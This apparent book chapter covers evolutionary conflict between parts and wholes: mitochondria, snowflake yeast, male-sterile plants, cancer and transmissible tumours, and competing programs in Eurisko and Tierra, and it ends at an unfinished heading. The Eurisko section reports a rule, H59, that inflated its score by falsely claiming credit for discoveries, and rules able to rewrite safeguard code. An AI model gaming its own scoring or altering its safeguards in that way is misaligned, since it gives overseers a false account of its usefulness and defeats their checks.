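The simulated plasmids stayed under control because they could not leave their cell. Many real parts also cannot survive or reproduce alone. Mitochondria cannot live outside a cell, and a honeybee worker cannot mate or found a colony. Such dependence is hard to reverse, although a few animal cells have become independent again as transmissible cancers. Dependence gives a part a stake in the whole's survival, but part and whole can still have conflicting interests in how the whole reproduces.

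### How dependence builds up

The free-living bacteria that became mitochondria must have had all the genes they needed to grow and divide. Human mitochondria use more than a thousand kinds of protein but have kept the genes for only 13. The genes for the rest are in the cell's nucleus, and many of them moved there from the mitochondria in stages:

1. A mitochondrion broke down, and a piece of its DNA became part of a chromosome in the nucleus.
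2. Mutations gave the new copy a switch that worked in the nucleus and a label that directed its protein back to the mitochondria.
3. The cell then had two working copies, so a mutation that destroyed the mitochondrial copy did little harm and could spread.

A cell can survive losing one of its many mitochondria but not its nucleus, so DNA moves mainly from mitochondria to the nucleus. A mitochondrion would have to regain hundreds of genes to live independently again.

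Symbionts, organisms that live in close association with a host, can lose genes without passing them to the host. The bacterium *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and makes amino acids that are scarce in plant sap. It has about 600 genes, while its relative *Escherichia coli*, which can live outside a host, has more than 4,000. If the aphid supplies a substance, the bacterium can lose the genes for making it with little harm. An aphid also passes only a small sample of its bacteria to each offspring, so slightly harmful losses can become established by chance. This bottleneck limits competition among the bacteria, but it also makes selection less effective at preserving their genes.

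Honeybee workers can still lay eggs, but fire ant workers have no ovaries, so they cannot reproduce even if their queen dies. Queens can also depend on workers. A honeybee queen, for example, cannot start a colony without a swarm of them.

Abilities like these are easier to lose than to regain. Many different mutations can break a gene, but few can repair it, and a complex trait may depend on many genes. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* explains that to recover such a trait in its original form, a lineage would have to retrace the steps by which it evolved. The chance of a reversal depends partly on how much has changed and how long ago.

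### The ratchet argument

A newly formed group has had no time to accumulate such losses. Snowflake yeast is a laboratory form of brewer's yeast that grows in branching clusters. It arises when a cell loses the gene *ACE2* and its daughter cells stay attached, which can happen within seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. A group that forms so easily might also break up easily if conditions began to favour single cells.

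Single cells sometimes have the advantage. Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, cite an experiment in which clustered yeast had 10 per cent lower fitness when researchers stopped selecting for cells that settle quickly. The fitness of clusters also depends on genetic background. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* reports that losing *ACE2* did not affect fitness by itself, but clusters had a strong advantage in yeast with certain changes to the control of cell division.

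Libby and Ratcliff (2014), in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, proposed that groups become stable as their cells acquire traits that help in a group but harm a cell living alone. One possible example is a higher rate of programmed cell death. In a large yeast cluster, dead cells form weak points where the cluster can break into smaller ones, whose cells get nutrients more easily. *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity* reports that this can increase the number of both cells and clusters. A lineage that returned to single-celled life with this trait would be at a disadvantage, because a cell living alone gains nothing from a tendency to die.

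Libby and colleagues modelled the argument with an environment that alternates between favouring groups and favouring single cells. The favoured type starts with a fitness of 1 and the other with 1 − c. A mutation that helps group cells raises their fitness by s when conditions favour groups and by s/5 when they do not. A ratcheting mutation also lowers a cell's fitness by s if the cell returns to living alone.

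When conditions favour single cells, leaving the group at first brings an advantage of c. After n ratcheting mutations of equal size, the advantage is

(1 − ns) − (1 − c + ns/5) = c − 1.2ns

If c is 0.1 and s is 0.03, which is close to the average in the model, three ratcheting mutations make the advantage of living alone slightly negative, even in the environment that once favoured it. Without the harm to single cells, the same change would take 17 mutations.

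In the simulations, groups that had spent longer in conditions that favoured them lasted longer after those conditions became unfavourable. When c was 0.5, however, ratcheting made no visible difference within the time simulated.

A second kind of ratchet makes the return to single-celled life rarer. When groups have the advantage, group cells that produce single cells leave offspring that do less well. In a simulation, cells at first switched type in one of every ten divisions, but evolved to switch in about one of every thousand.

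The two kinds can reinforce each other. Suppose conditions change every ten generations and each type has a 10 per cent advantage in its own environment. The population then grows fastest if cells switch type in about one division in five. If ratcheting mutations cut the single cells' advantage to 7 per cent, the best switching rate falls below one in a million divisions.

The model assumes ratcheting mutations are available, and Libby and colleagues say only experiments can show how common these mutations are. They also note that being locked into groups would harm species that need both single-celled and group forms, such as the social amoebae.

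### Five thousand generations of snowflake yeast

An experiment that began in 2018 shows how far simple groups can evolve, although it has yet to show that they are locked into group life. Researchers grow snowflake yeast in liquid and each day transfer the clusters that settle fastest, which favours large ones. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, reported the first 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations. Five of the 15 populations could not use oxygen, and these changed the most:

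| Average across the five populations | At the start | After 600 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster radius | 16 micrometres | 434 micrometres |
| Cells per cluster | About 100 | About 450,000 |
| Cell length divided by width | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The clusters grew about 20,000 times larger in volume and became visible to the naked eye. At first, longer cells reduced the strain of packing inside a cluster. Later, the branches became so tangled that a cluster held together even when bonds between its cells broke. In the population that the researchers tested mechanically, clusters had become more than 10,000 times tougher. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because too little oxygen reaches the cells inside a large cluster.

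The researchers deleted *ACE2* before the experiment began, and an ordinary mutation could not restore the missing gene, so the clusters' persistence is not evidence of an evolved ratchet.

In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the populations to 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. Within the first 50 days, yeast with four sets of chromosomes had replaced ancestors with two as the dominant type in all ten. The extra sets made cells larger and longer, which made clusters larger. The yeast kept roughly four sets for the next 950 days, although such yeast usually loses the extra sets within a few hundred generations in the laboratory.

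To test whether this change was permanent, Tong and colleagues grew 40 populations from the 1,000-day yeast on a solid surface, where smaller clusters do better. After 70 days, or about 500 generations, most had evolved smaller clusters. Twenty-two had lost chromosome copies, and nine of these had returned to roughly two sets. They also examined 25 variants that had spontaneously lost the ability to form large clusters. In 24 of them, the number of chromosomes had changed, usually because they had gained or lost copies of only one or two chromosomes.

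Continued selection is therefore a better explanation than a ratchet for why the extra chromosomes lasted. But the experiment tested whether large size could be reversed, and becoming smaller is not the same as returning to single-celled life. Some snowflake yeast did make that return in an earlier experiment, where strong selection against recently evolved clusters quickly produced single cells in every line. Even so, *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2025) found that the earliest adaptations in yeast lineages had lasting effects on their later evolution.

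The long-term experiment has now passed 1,500 days, or 7,500 generations. Bozdag, who started it, says that the changes have reduced the fitness of single cells and entrenched group life, but that this is still under study. Libby and colleagues suggest testing a suspected ratcheting trait directly by comparing yeast with and without it, both in clusters and as single cells. If the trait is a ratchet, it should help yeast in clusters and harm single cells.

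### Mitochondria that disable pollen

Mitochondria have been dependent parts for far longer than snowflake yeast has existed, yet in many flowering plants they still conflict with the nucleus. In cytoplasmic male sterility, a mitochondrial gene prevents a plant from making working pollen. The plant can still make seeds with pollen from other plants, and it may make more of them because it puts fewer resources into pollen.

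In most of these species, mitochondria pass to the next generation only through seeds, while nuclear genes also pass through pollen. Suppose an ordinary plant bears 10 seeds and fathers 10 on other plants, while a male-sterile plant bears 12 and fathers none. If a plant carries one copy of a nuclear gene, half of the seeds it bears and half of those it fathers inherit that copy.

| | Ordinary plant | Male-sterile plant |
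|---|---|---|
| Seeds borne | 10 | 12 |
| Seeds fathered | 10 | 0 |
| Seeds with the plant's mitochondria | 10 | 12 |
| Seeds with a given single-copy nuclear gene | 10 | 6 |

The mitochondrial gene spreads because it gets into 12 seeds instead of ten. The nuclear gene gets into only six, and the plant would have to bear 20 seeds to make up for the lost pollen. The conflict arises because mitochondria are inherited only through seeds. If they were inherited equally through pollen, a mitochondrial gene that disabled pollen would also lose that way of being passed on.

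A nuclear gene that restores pollen can spread in response. Its advantage grows as male-sterile plants become common, because the remaining pollen producers each father more seeds. If half the plants are male-sterile and pollen is still plentiful, each pollen producer fathers 22 seeds on average. A restored plant that bears ten seeds would then pass a single-copy nuclear gene to 16 offspring, compared with six if it were still male-sterile.

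Many of the mitochondrial genes that cause male sterility in plants are patchworks of other mitochondrial sequences. Most known restorer genes, the nuclear genes that restore fertility, make proteins that enter the mitochondria and interfere with the sterility gene's RNA. Mitochondria already depend on proteins from the nucleus, so the nucleus can use the same route to control them.

As with Dox and its suppressor in fruit flies, a restored population can look free of conflict while still carrying the sterility gene. Crosses can separate that gene from its restorer. Plant breeders obtained male-sterile sunflowers by crossing two species, and they use such plants to produce hybrid seed. In wild thyme the conflict is visible, because plants that make no pollen grow alongside ordinary ones and outnumber them in many populations.

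### Useful parts and controllable parts

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that "intelligent units may be more useful, but simpler units are more easily controlled." In their account, a whole coordinates its parts by shaping the information and incentives they receive. A capable part can do more with that information, but it may also find ways to benefit itself that harm the whole.

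Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point to mitochondria, which depend on nuclear genes, and to specialized insect castes, which have smaller brains. They add that among social mammals, species that live in groups of closer relatives tend to have smaller brains. However, simpler parts may produce fewer new behaviours. Human societies are their main exception to this simplification. People remain capable and move between groups, while institutions use reputation, punishment and payment to bring individual interests closer to those of the group.

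Cytoplasmic male sterility shows that a simple part can still escape control. Plant mitochondria have genes for only a few dozen proteins, but one new gene can be enough to disable pollen. The nucleus probably benefits less from this simplicity than from having thousands of genes in which a mutation that restores pollen might arise. Moving genes out of the mitochondria increased this imbalance in gene number, but that does not mean the genes moved because it made control easier.

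### Control or decay

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest two reasons why a whole might evolve simpler parts. General abilities may be wasteful in a part with a specialized job, or they may threaten the whole's control. A third possibility is that parts become simpler without benefiting the whole, because mutations can destroy abilities that a part no longer uses.

Decay explains much of the gene loss in symbionts. Parasitic bacteria that live inside cells have also lost many genes, and the leprosy bacterium carries more than 1,000 disabled ones. Its host gains nothing by keeping it alive in a simpler form, so host control is an unlikely explanation. *Buchnera* could have lost many of its genes in the same way, although this does not rule out some control by the aphid.

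Control also has to benefit whoever exercises it. Frank argues that a host may "domesticate" its symbionts by blocking competition among them, but this ability may not spread if the host gains nothing directly. It could still spread if related hosts share symbionts and compete with other groups of hosts. Similarly, easier control in the distant future cannot explain why an early step in the transfer of genes to the nucleus spread.

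Selection for a balance between the parts of a whole could also make those parts dependent on each other. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with mixtures of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, researchers discarded half of 60 mixtures and used samples of the rest to start new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance, both colours survived. Rainey expects continued selection of this kind to favour cells that interact in ways that preserve the balance, and eventually to make the two types more dependent on each other. The experiment did not show that they had become dependent.

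The evidence for control is stronger in insect colonies. Honeybee workers give most female larvae a diet on which they cannot develop into queens. In *Melipona* bees, future queens and workers grow in similar cells with similar amounts of food, so larvae have more influence over what they become. Far more develop into queens than the colony needs, and workers kill most of the surplus. Controlling the larvae's food prevents this conflict. The diet restricts what a honeybee worker becomes, but she still has the genes needed to make a queen. In insect castes with smaller brains, the reduction might simply save tissue that their work does not require.

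Genetic decay is enough to explain many losses in symbionts, and the best evidence for control comes from restrictions on how insects develop. The evolutionary record therefore does not show that parts generally became simpler because simplicity made them easier to control. Decay would not simplify AI agents that people copy exactly, because an exact copy keeps even the abilities it never uses. Developers who wanted simpler agents would have to remove those abilities or train agents without them.

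## Cancer and the decay of control over cells

Most cells in an animal's body cannot survive outside it, but they keep the genes for growth and division because the body needs new cells throughout life. Cancer develops when a lineage of cells escapes the limits on growth and division and multiplies in a way that harms the body. The single-cell bottleneck keeps nearly all such lineages out of the next generation, but it cannot protect the body in which they arise. Several layers of defence do that, and they generally work for about as long as an animal would live in the wild.

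### Five things cells do for the body

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) identifies five ways cells in a body cooperate and describes cancer as a breakdown of that cooperation.

| Function | In a healthy body | In cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting division | Most cells divide only when the tissue needs new ones | Cells keep dividing |
| Dying when required | Damaged, infected or surplus cells destroy themselves | Cells survive when they should die |
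| Dividing labour | Cells specialize, for example as muscle or skin | Cells fail to specialize and form disorganized masses |
| Sharing resources | Blood carries oxygen and nutrients to every tissue | Tumours attract blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Maintaining their surroundings | Cells maintain the protein scaffolding between them | Cells break down the scaffolding, which lets them invade |

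The first two failures increase the number of abnormal cells, and the other three change the conditions those cells live in. Aktipis and colleagues found failures of both kinds in every report of cancer or cancer-like growth they reviewed, across animals, plants, fungi and algae. They suggest that both kinds may be necessary. For example, a mass of dividing cells soon runs short of oxygen unless it gets more blood.

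Strictly speaking, a growth is cancer only if it invades through the membrane beneath its tissue or spreads to other parts of the body. This rarely happens in plants, whose rigid cell walls hold cells in place. Plants develop tumours, but these seem to be less deadly than animal tumours.

### One lineage in the lining of the mouth

A cancer usually needs several mutations in the same lineage. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, sequenced DNA from the cheek swabs of 1,042 people and compared the mutations with those in head and neck cancers. The study did not follow any lineage from its first mutation to a cancer, but the comparison suggests how one might progress:

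1. A cell in the lining of the mouth acquires roughly 23 single-letter changes to its DNA each year, and most make no difference. One of them disables *NOTCH1*, a gene for a receptor that picks up signals from neighbouring cells. The cell's descendants become more likely to go on dividing instead of maturing, so they displace their neighbours and form a clone, a group of cells descended from one founder.
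2. A cell in this clone loses the use of *TP53*. The protein from this gene, p53, stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing or makes them die. The cell's descendants now survive damage that would normally have killed them.
3. One of those descendants loses *CDKN2A*, another gene that restrains division.
4. A mutation in *HLA-A* or *B2M* then reduces the display of protein fragments on the cell's surface. Immune cells use these fragments to recognize abnormal cells.
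5. The growing tumour attracts blood vessels, and its cells break through the membrane beneath them.

The first step is common and seems nearly harmless. In people aged 65 to 85, about 10 per cent of the cells in the lining of the mouth have a *NOTCH1* mutation, compared with 16 per cent of head and neck cancers. *TP53* mutations occur in about 3 per cent of the cells but 69 per cent of the cancers, so *TP53* mutations probably contribute to the disease.

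Mutations in *CDKN2A*, *HLA-A* and *B2M* are common in the cancers, but Lawson and colleagues found little or no sign that they help cells multiply in healthy tissue. These mutations probably help a lineage only at a later stage. For instance, evading immune cells gives a clone little advantage if they are not attacking it.

To detect selection, the researchers compared mutations that alter a protein with mutations that do not. If neither kind affected a cell's success, both would be as common as chance predicts. In 46 genes, protein-altering mutations were more common than that, which suggests that cells with them left more descendants. Selection also worked against some mutations. In 17 genes that cells need to survive, mutations that cut the protein short were about 31 per cent rarer than expected.

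Selection may restore some cooperation inside an advanced tumour, though this cooperation would benefit the tumour rather than the body. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that colonies of cancer cells that produce growth factors for one another could outcompete colonies that do not.

### Layers of defence

The first defence is DNA repair, which corrects most damage before the cell copies its DNA. Bowhead whales can live more than 200 years, and *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) attributes this partly to their unusually good DNA repair.

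If repair fails or a cell divides abnormally, p53 and other proteins can stop the cell from dividing or trigger its death. Many cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because their chromosome ends shorten at each division. An enzyme called telomerase can rebuild the ends, but the body cells of rodent species heavier than 10 kilograms suppress it, according to Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*.

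Tissue structure limits how far a mutant cell can spread, even if it survives. The lining of the intestine contains many small pits called crypts. A few stem cells at the bottom of each crypt produce all its other cells, which move upwards and fall off within days. A mutation in one of these short-lived cells disappears with it, and a mutant stem cell can at first replace only the other stem cells in its own crypt. But crypts can split in two, so a mutant that takes over its crypt may still spread slowly.

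The immune system is a further layer. It kills some abnormal cells, but it can also help a tumour, because inflammation encourages growth.

Several defences together are much stronger than one, though not as strong as multiplying their failure rates would imply. Suppose a cancer needs two particular mutations, each with a one in a million chance of occurring in a given cell. The chance that a given cell gets both is one in a trillion. But if the first mutation lets the cell grow into a clone of a million cells, on average one of them will get the second. Losing p53 also weakens the defences, because it disables two responses at once and lets further mutations build up.

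### Why protection fades with age

Defences against cancer evolved because they helped animals to reproduce, and they contribute less to reproduction as animals get older. If 70 per cent of the animals in a wild population survive each year, about 49 per cent are alive after two years, but only 3 per cent after ten. A gene that prevents a fatal cancer at age two can help nearly half of its carriers, while one that prevents a fatal cancer at ten can help at most 3 per cent. If the second gene also makes young animals slightly less fertile, selection will probably remove it.

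*Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2022) describes the general prediction that species should evolve protection against life-threatening damage, but that selection is too weak to extend it far beyond the age animals typically reach in the wild. People and zoo animals often live longer than that, and their cells keep accumulating mutations.

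Selection among the cells of a body favours lineages that multiply faster now, even if they kill the body, and themselves, within a few years. Almost no cancer can spread to another body, so a tumour that evolves a way to evade the immune system cannot pass it on to tumours in later generations. Each new cancer starts from normal cells, whereas improvements in the body's defences pass to offspring through eggs and sperm. Selfish genetic elements such as the SR chromosome in fruit flies can also pass on their adaptations, because they are inherited through the germ line.

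### Bigger bodies and longer lives

A larger body has more cells that could become cancerous, and a longer life gives them more time. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox.

A simple model shows how large the difference ought to be. For many cancers, risk rises with roughly the sixth power of age, as one would expect if five or six mutations were necessary. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives the formula

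K ≈ D × t⁶

where K is a species' underlying risk, D is its body size and t is its lifespan. Doubling body size doubles the risk, but doubling lifespan multiplies it by 64. With Peto's figures, the risk for a human would be 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 730 billion times the risk for a mouse. The formula cannot give a real probability at this scale, but it implies that human cells are far better protected than those of mice.

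The same problem would arise in any whole whose parts can go wrong independently, because adding parts adds risk unless control over each part improves. Identical copies of an AI model are different, because they are likely to share any fault found in one of them.

Lower mutation rates explain some of the extra protection. Cagan and colleagues sequenced 208 intestinal crypts from 56 animals of 16 mammal species. Human cells gained about 47 single-letter mutations a year and mouse cells about 796. Across species, lifespan varied about 30-fold, but the number of mutations per cell at the end of life varied only about threefold and averaged around 3,200. If the chance of each necessary mutation is proportional to the overall mutation rate, the 17-fold difference in that rate between humans and mice reduces the expected gap in cancer risk from 730 billion-fold to about 30,000-fold.

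Most of what remains comes from the number of cells, and mutation rates do little to offset that. A giraffe is about 23,000 times heavier than a naked mole-rat, but the two have similar lifespans and similar mutation rates (99 and 93 mutations a year). After Cagan and colleagues accounted for lifespan, body mass explained no significant part of the variation in mutation rate. Their results fit the idea that selection has lowered mutation rates in long-lived species, perhaps to slow ageing as well as to prevent cancer. Large animals must have other ways to protect their additional cells.

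Elephants may have evolved an extra defence against cancer. According to *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans*, their genome has 19 extra copies of *TP53*, and the pathway the gene controls is unusually active. Damaged cells may therefore be more likely to die before they can form a tumour. Even so, *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found growths of some kind in about 41 per cent of Asian elephants, while estimates for malignant tumours range from 0.4 to 14.6 per cent.

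Surveys of zoo animals disagree about whether larger species get more cancer:

- Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, studied deaths in 191 mammal species. They found no significant relationship between body mass and the risk of dying from cancer. Their best estimate was a fall of about 3 per cent in that risk for each doubling of body mass.
- *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species and found that tumours, including malignant ones, became more common as adult weight increased. Lynch notes that this result depended on the statistical method.
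- Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They also found more malignant tumours in larger species and concluded that the paradox does not exist.

Compton and colleagues replied that this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding of the paradox, because Peto's point was that cancer should increase with the number of cells, and a modest increase is still far smaller than that would predict. Butler and colleagues themselves argue that birds and mammals evolved better control over cell growth as they became larger. They estimate that a history of rapid growth in body size has reduced the expected rate of malignancy in Asian elephants by 56 per cent. Compton and colleagues question this estimate too, because the measure behind it does not distinguish species that rapidly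 became smaller from those that rapidly became larger.

Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several of the surveys and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but slightly fewer deaths from cancer. Both findings were uncertain because most species had few post-mortem records. To check the effect of sample size, they shuffled the sample sizes among species while keeping each species' cancer rate the same. The link between body mass and malignancy in mammals remained significant in 42 of 50 trials. Zoo animals also have unnatural diets and may survive to ages that few would reach in the wild.

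The disagreement is therefore mainly over whether cancer rises slightly with body size or not at all. Either result is far below the increase expected from the number of cells, so the case for better control in larger animals does not depend on which survey is right.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Not every expanding clone can be a step towards cancer, or older people would have far more tumours than they do. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* reports that clones with an advantage over their neighbours cover less than 10 per cent of the lining of the oesophagus in people in their twenties, but up to 80 per cent in some people over 60. Other tissues have fewer such clones. *The somatic mutation landscape of normal gastric epithelium* reports that they cover about 8 per cent of the stomach lining by the age of 60.

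A mutant lineage can take over a whole tissue without destroying it, as an experiment in mice shows. Researchers switched on a gene that blocks Notch signalling, the pathway that includes *NOTCH1*, in scattered cells of the oesophagus. *Cell competition*, a 2015 review, reports that the descendants of these cells replaced the entire lining. A year or more later the mice were healthy and had no tumours there. The mutant cells at first produced too many dividing cells, but they returned to a normal balance once no ordinary cells remained. The tissue had also become about 30 per cent more crowded, which may have restored the balance, though the mechanism was unknown.

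Some clones may even protect the body. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, gave mice drinking water containing a chemical found in tobacco smoke. Ten days after the treatment ended, each oesophagus had hundreds of microscopic tumours, some with only about 20 cells. Most disappeared over the following months. A year after such treatment, mice have an average of about one tumour each.

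The tumour cells were not dying or dividing abnormally, and tumours disappeared just as fast in mice without a normal immune system. The researchers therefore tested whether the tumours were being outcompeted by mutant clones in the surrounding tissue. Tumours disappeared faster when the researchers introduced highly competitive clones, and more tumours survived when they gave mice a drug that blocks Notch signalling throughout the tissue, which removed the advantage of clones with Notch mutations. Images suggest that the expanding clones squeeze small tumours out of the lining.

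This resembles policing in insects because it removes defectors, but the clones are only competing for space. Colom and colleagues sequenced 141 tumours and found that over 98 per cent of those still present after a year had mutations in *Notch1*, *Atp2a2* or both. A process that removes most early tumours may therefore leave behind the ones best able to compete. The published version of the study, *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, describes the early growths as pre-malignant. Nobody yet knows whether the same thing happens in people.

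The effect of a mutation also depends on the neighbouring cells. *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* reports that clones with a mutant p53 gene took over most of the oesophagus within a year in otherwise untreated mice, but covered only 5.5 per cent of it in mice whose tissue already contained many other mutants.

Medical treatment can change which clones have the advantage. *Cancer treatment alters mutant selection in normal esophagus* examined healthy tissue from 70 patients with oesophageal cancer and found that clones with *TP53* mutations had expanded in those who received chemotherapy together with radiation. Growth alone is therefore a poor measure of a clone's danger, because a fast-growing clone may be harmless or even useful, and a treatment meant to remove a cancer can favour a more dangerous clone.

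### Selection or lost signals

Most of this evidence fits the view that cancer is evolution within the body. Mutations make some cells leave more descendants than others, and the successful lineages accumulate further mutations. The excess of protein-altering mutations in the mouth and the experiments on mouse tumours both support this view. The view explains less well why many cells with cancer-related mutations go on behaving normally for decades.

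The developmental biologist Michael Levin emphasizes communication instead. Cells constantly exchange chemical, mechanical and electrical signals that help determine when they divide and what they become. On his account, a cell that loses contact with these signals may go back to behaving like a single-celled organism, treating the rest of the body as its environment. Levin and two colleagues argue in *Design for an Individual* that a body's cells need not be genetically identical to act as a unit. If that is right, genetic differences alone cannot explain why cooperation breaks down.

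Experiments on frogs provide some support. In 2011 Levin's group changed the voltage across the membranes of a small set of cells in tadpoles. Pigment cells elsewhere in the body then multiplied, changed shape and invaded tissues where they do not belong, although the researchers had not altered the pigment cells' genes. In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin gave frog embryos cancer-causing genes, which led to tumour-like growths. Fewer growths formed when the researchers added ion channels that made the voltage inside the cells more negative, even though the genes were still active.

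An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected cells from a mouse tumour called a teratocarcinoma into early mouse embryos, and some of the cells' descendants became part of normal tissues in healthy mice. But teratocarcinomas come from cells that resemble those of an early embryo, and the cells in this experiment had largely normal chromosomes. Cells from most adult cancers have much more genetic damage and might not respond to an embryo's signals.

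The two explanations imply different remedies. If selection is the main cause, doctors should try to remove the advantage of dangerous lineages or avoid treatments that favour them. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* describes fruit flies in which high insulin levels helped one kind of mutant cell outcompete normal cells, and the diabetes drug metformin suppressed the resulting tumours. If lost signals are the main cause, restoring communication between cells might make abnormal cells behave normally again without killing them.

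The explanations are compatible because lost signals can explain how an individual cell behaves, while selection can explain why such cells become common. They can overlap, as they do with the receptor *NOTCH1*. A cell that loses this receptor no longer responds to a signal from its neighbours, and this gives its descendants an advantage.

Selection will probably also determine how long a remedy lasts. The frog experiments were short and did not give large, varied populations of tumour cells much time to evolve. In a long-lived tumour, any cell that stopped responding to the restored signals could multiply faster than the rest, so the treatment might fail in the same way as the body's own controls. Restoring signals seems more promising where cells have few mutations, or where not responding to the signals gives a cell no advantage.

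### Cancers that spread between animals

Unlike most cancers, transmissible cancers can outlive their host. They are rare because the immune systems of most vertebrates reject cells from other individuals, and because the cancer cells need a way to reach a new host.

A genital tumour in dogs spreads mainly during mating. The tumour cells in affected dogs around the world carry the genes of a single animal that lived several thousand years ago, not those of the dogs they grow in. The immune system sometimes shrinks the tumour, and most dogs survive.

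Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which arose separately and spread when the animals bite one another. Biologists first noticed the older one in 1996, and it has since killed most of the devils in many areas. Its cells display few of the surface proteins that would let the immune system recognize them as foreign. A change like this would disappear with the host in an ordinary tumour, but in a transmissible one it passes to the next host with the cells, so these cancers can adapt to defences over many hosts, as other parasites do.

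Soft-shell clams get a cancer of the blood cells that affected up to 95 per cent of the animals in some populations, according to Aktipis and colleagues, who described its origin as unclear. In the same year, 2015, Michael Metzger and colleagues published genetic tests showing that cancer cells from clams at distant sites along the Atlantic coast of North America matched one another but not the clams they were taken from. The cells had descended from a single clam and probably spread through seawater.

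These lineages still need animal hosts but no longer depend on any particular one. Selection now favours cells that reach new hosts as well as cells that divide quickly, and a tumour that kills its host before spreading leaves no descendants. The dog tumour has lasted so long that it has several times replaced mitochondria in its cells with mitochondria from host dogs. Those mitochondria have since spread with the tumour to other dogs.

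## Computer programs whose parts competed

Biologists usually have to reconstruct how a cheating gene or cell gained its advantage, but computer scientists can build a system of competing parts and record every copy and every payment. Since the 1980s, several such systems have produced parts that gained without helping the whole, usually in ways their designers had not expected.

### A rule that claimed other rules' discoveries

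Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on Eurisko in 1976. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes it as a program that learned by discovery. It applied rules of thumb to a subject such as mathematics or circuit design, and could apply the rules to one another to create new ones. Each rule had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to rules with a higher Worth.

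H59, one of the first rules that Eurisko created, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why until they watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that the rule did nothing useful.

This was hard to prevent because the rules could change Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rules could not modify it.

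A second faulty rule called for deleting every rule that Eurisko had created. The faulty rule was one of these, and Eurisko happened to delete it early, which ended the problem.

In 1981 Eurisko also designed the winning fleet for a national war-game tournament, largely by finding loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew's size to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough. Lenat wanted the program as a whole to exploit the game's rules, whereas H59 was one part of the program exploiting its internal scoring system.

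H59 is a single case, which Lenat described in one paragraph. It may now be possible to study it further. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* describes finding the code in 2023, and seveno4's *EURISKO* explains how to run it.

### Programs that ran their neighbours' code

The programs in Tierra, a simulation by the biologist Thomas Ray, copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, without anyone scoring them. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started with one program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. To reproduce, the program found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory and ran its copying routine. Random errors produced variation. When the memory was nearly full, the system removed programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that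 made the most errors.

A single mutation could turn the marker in front of the copying routine into an end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring.

Such an offspring could not reproduce alone. But if a program did not find the copying routine in its own code, it searched the memory around it. Ray had prevented programs from overwriting one another, but they could still read and run one another's code. The short program could therefore copy itself with a neighbour's routine. The neighbour lost nothing directly, but it now had a smaller competitor, which had the advantage when conditions favoured small programs. When these parasites became too common, many could not find a host nearby, and their numbers fell.

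Some 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame it. Another description of Tierra, *immunity*, reports that the advantage shifted repeatedly between hosts and parasites.

Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the host's. From then on, the processor made copies of the host. These hosts drove the parasites extinct.

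The surviving programs were closely related, and Ray argues that this allowed cooperation to evolve. New programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Programs of only 27 instructions then evolved to sit between two cooperators and capture control as it passed.

Tierra's parasites are closer to the parasitic molecules that threatened the first genomes than to defecting parts in the strict sense, because the programs did not belong to a larger whole. The cooperating programs did form groups, but the groups did not reproduce as units. Nothing like a bottleneck separated cooperators from cheaters, so the theory of selection within groups would predict the later invasion, although Ray did not test that explanation.

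### Paying rules for their contribution

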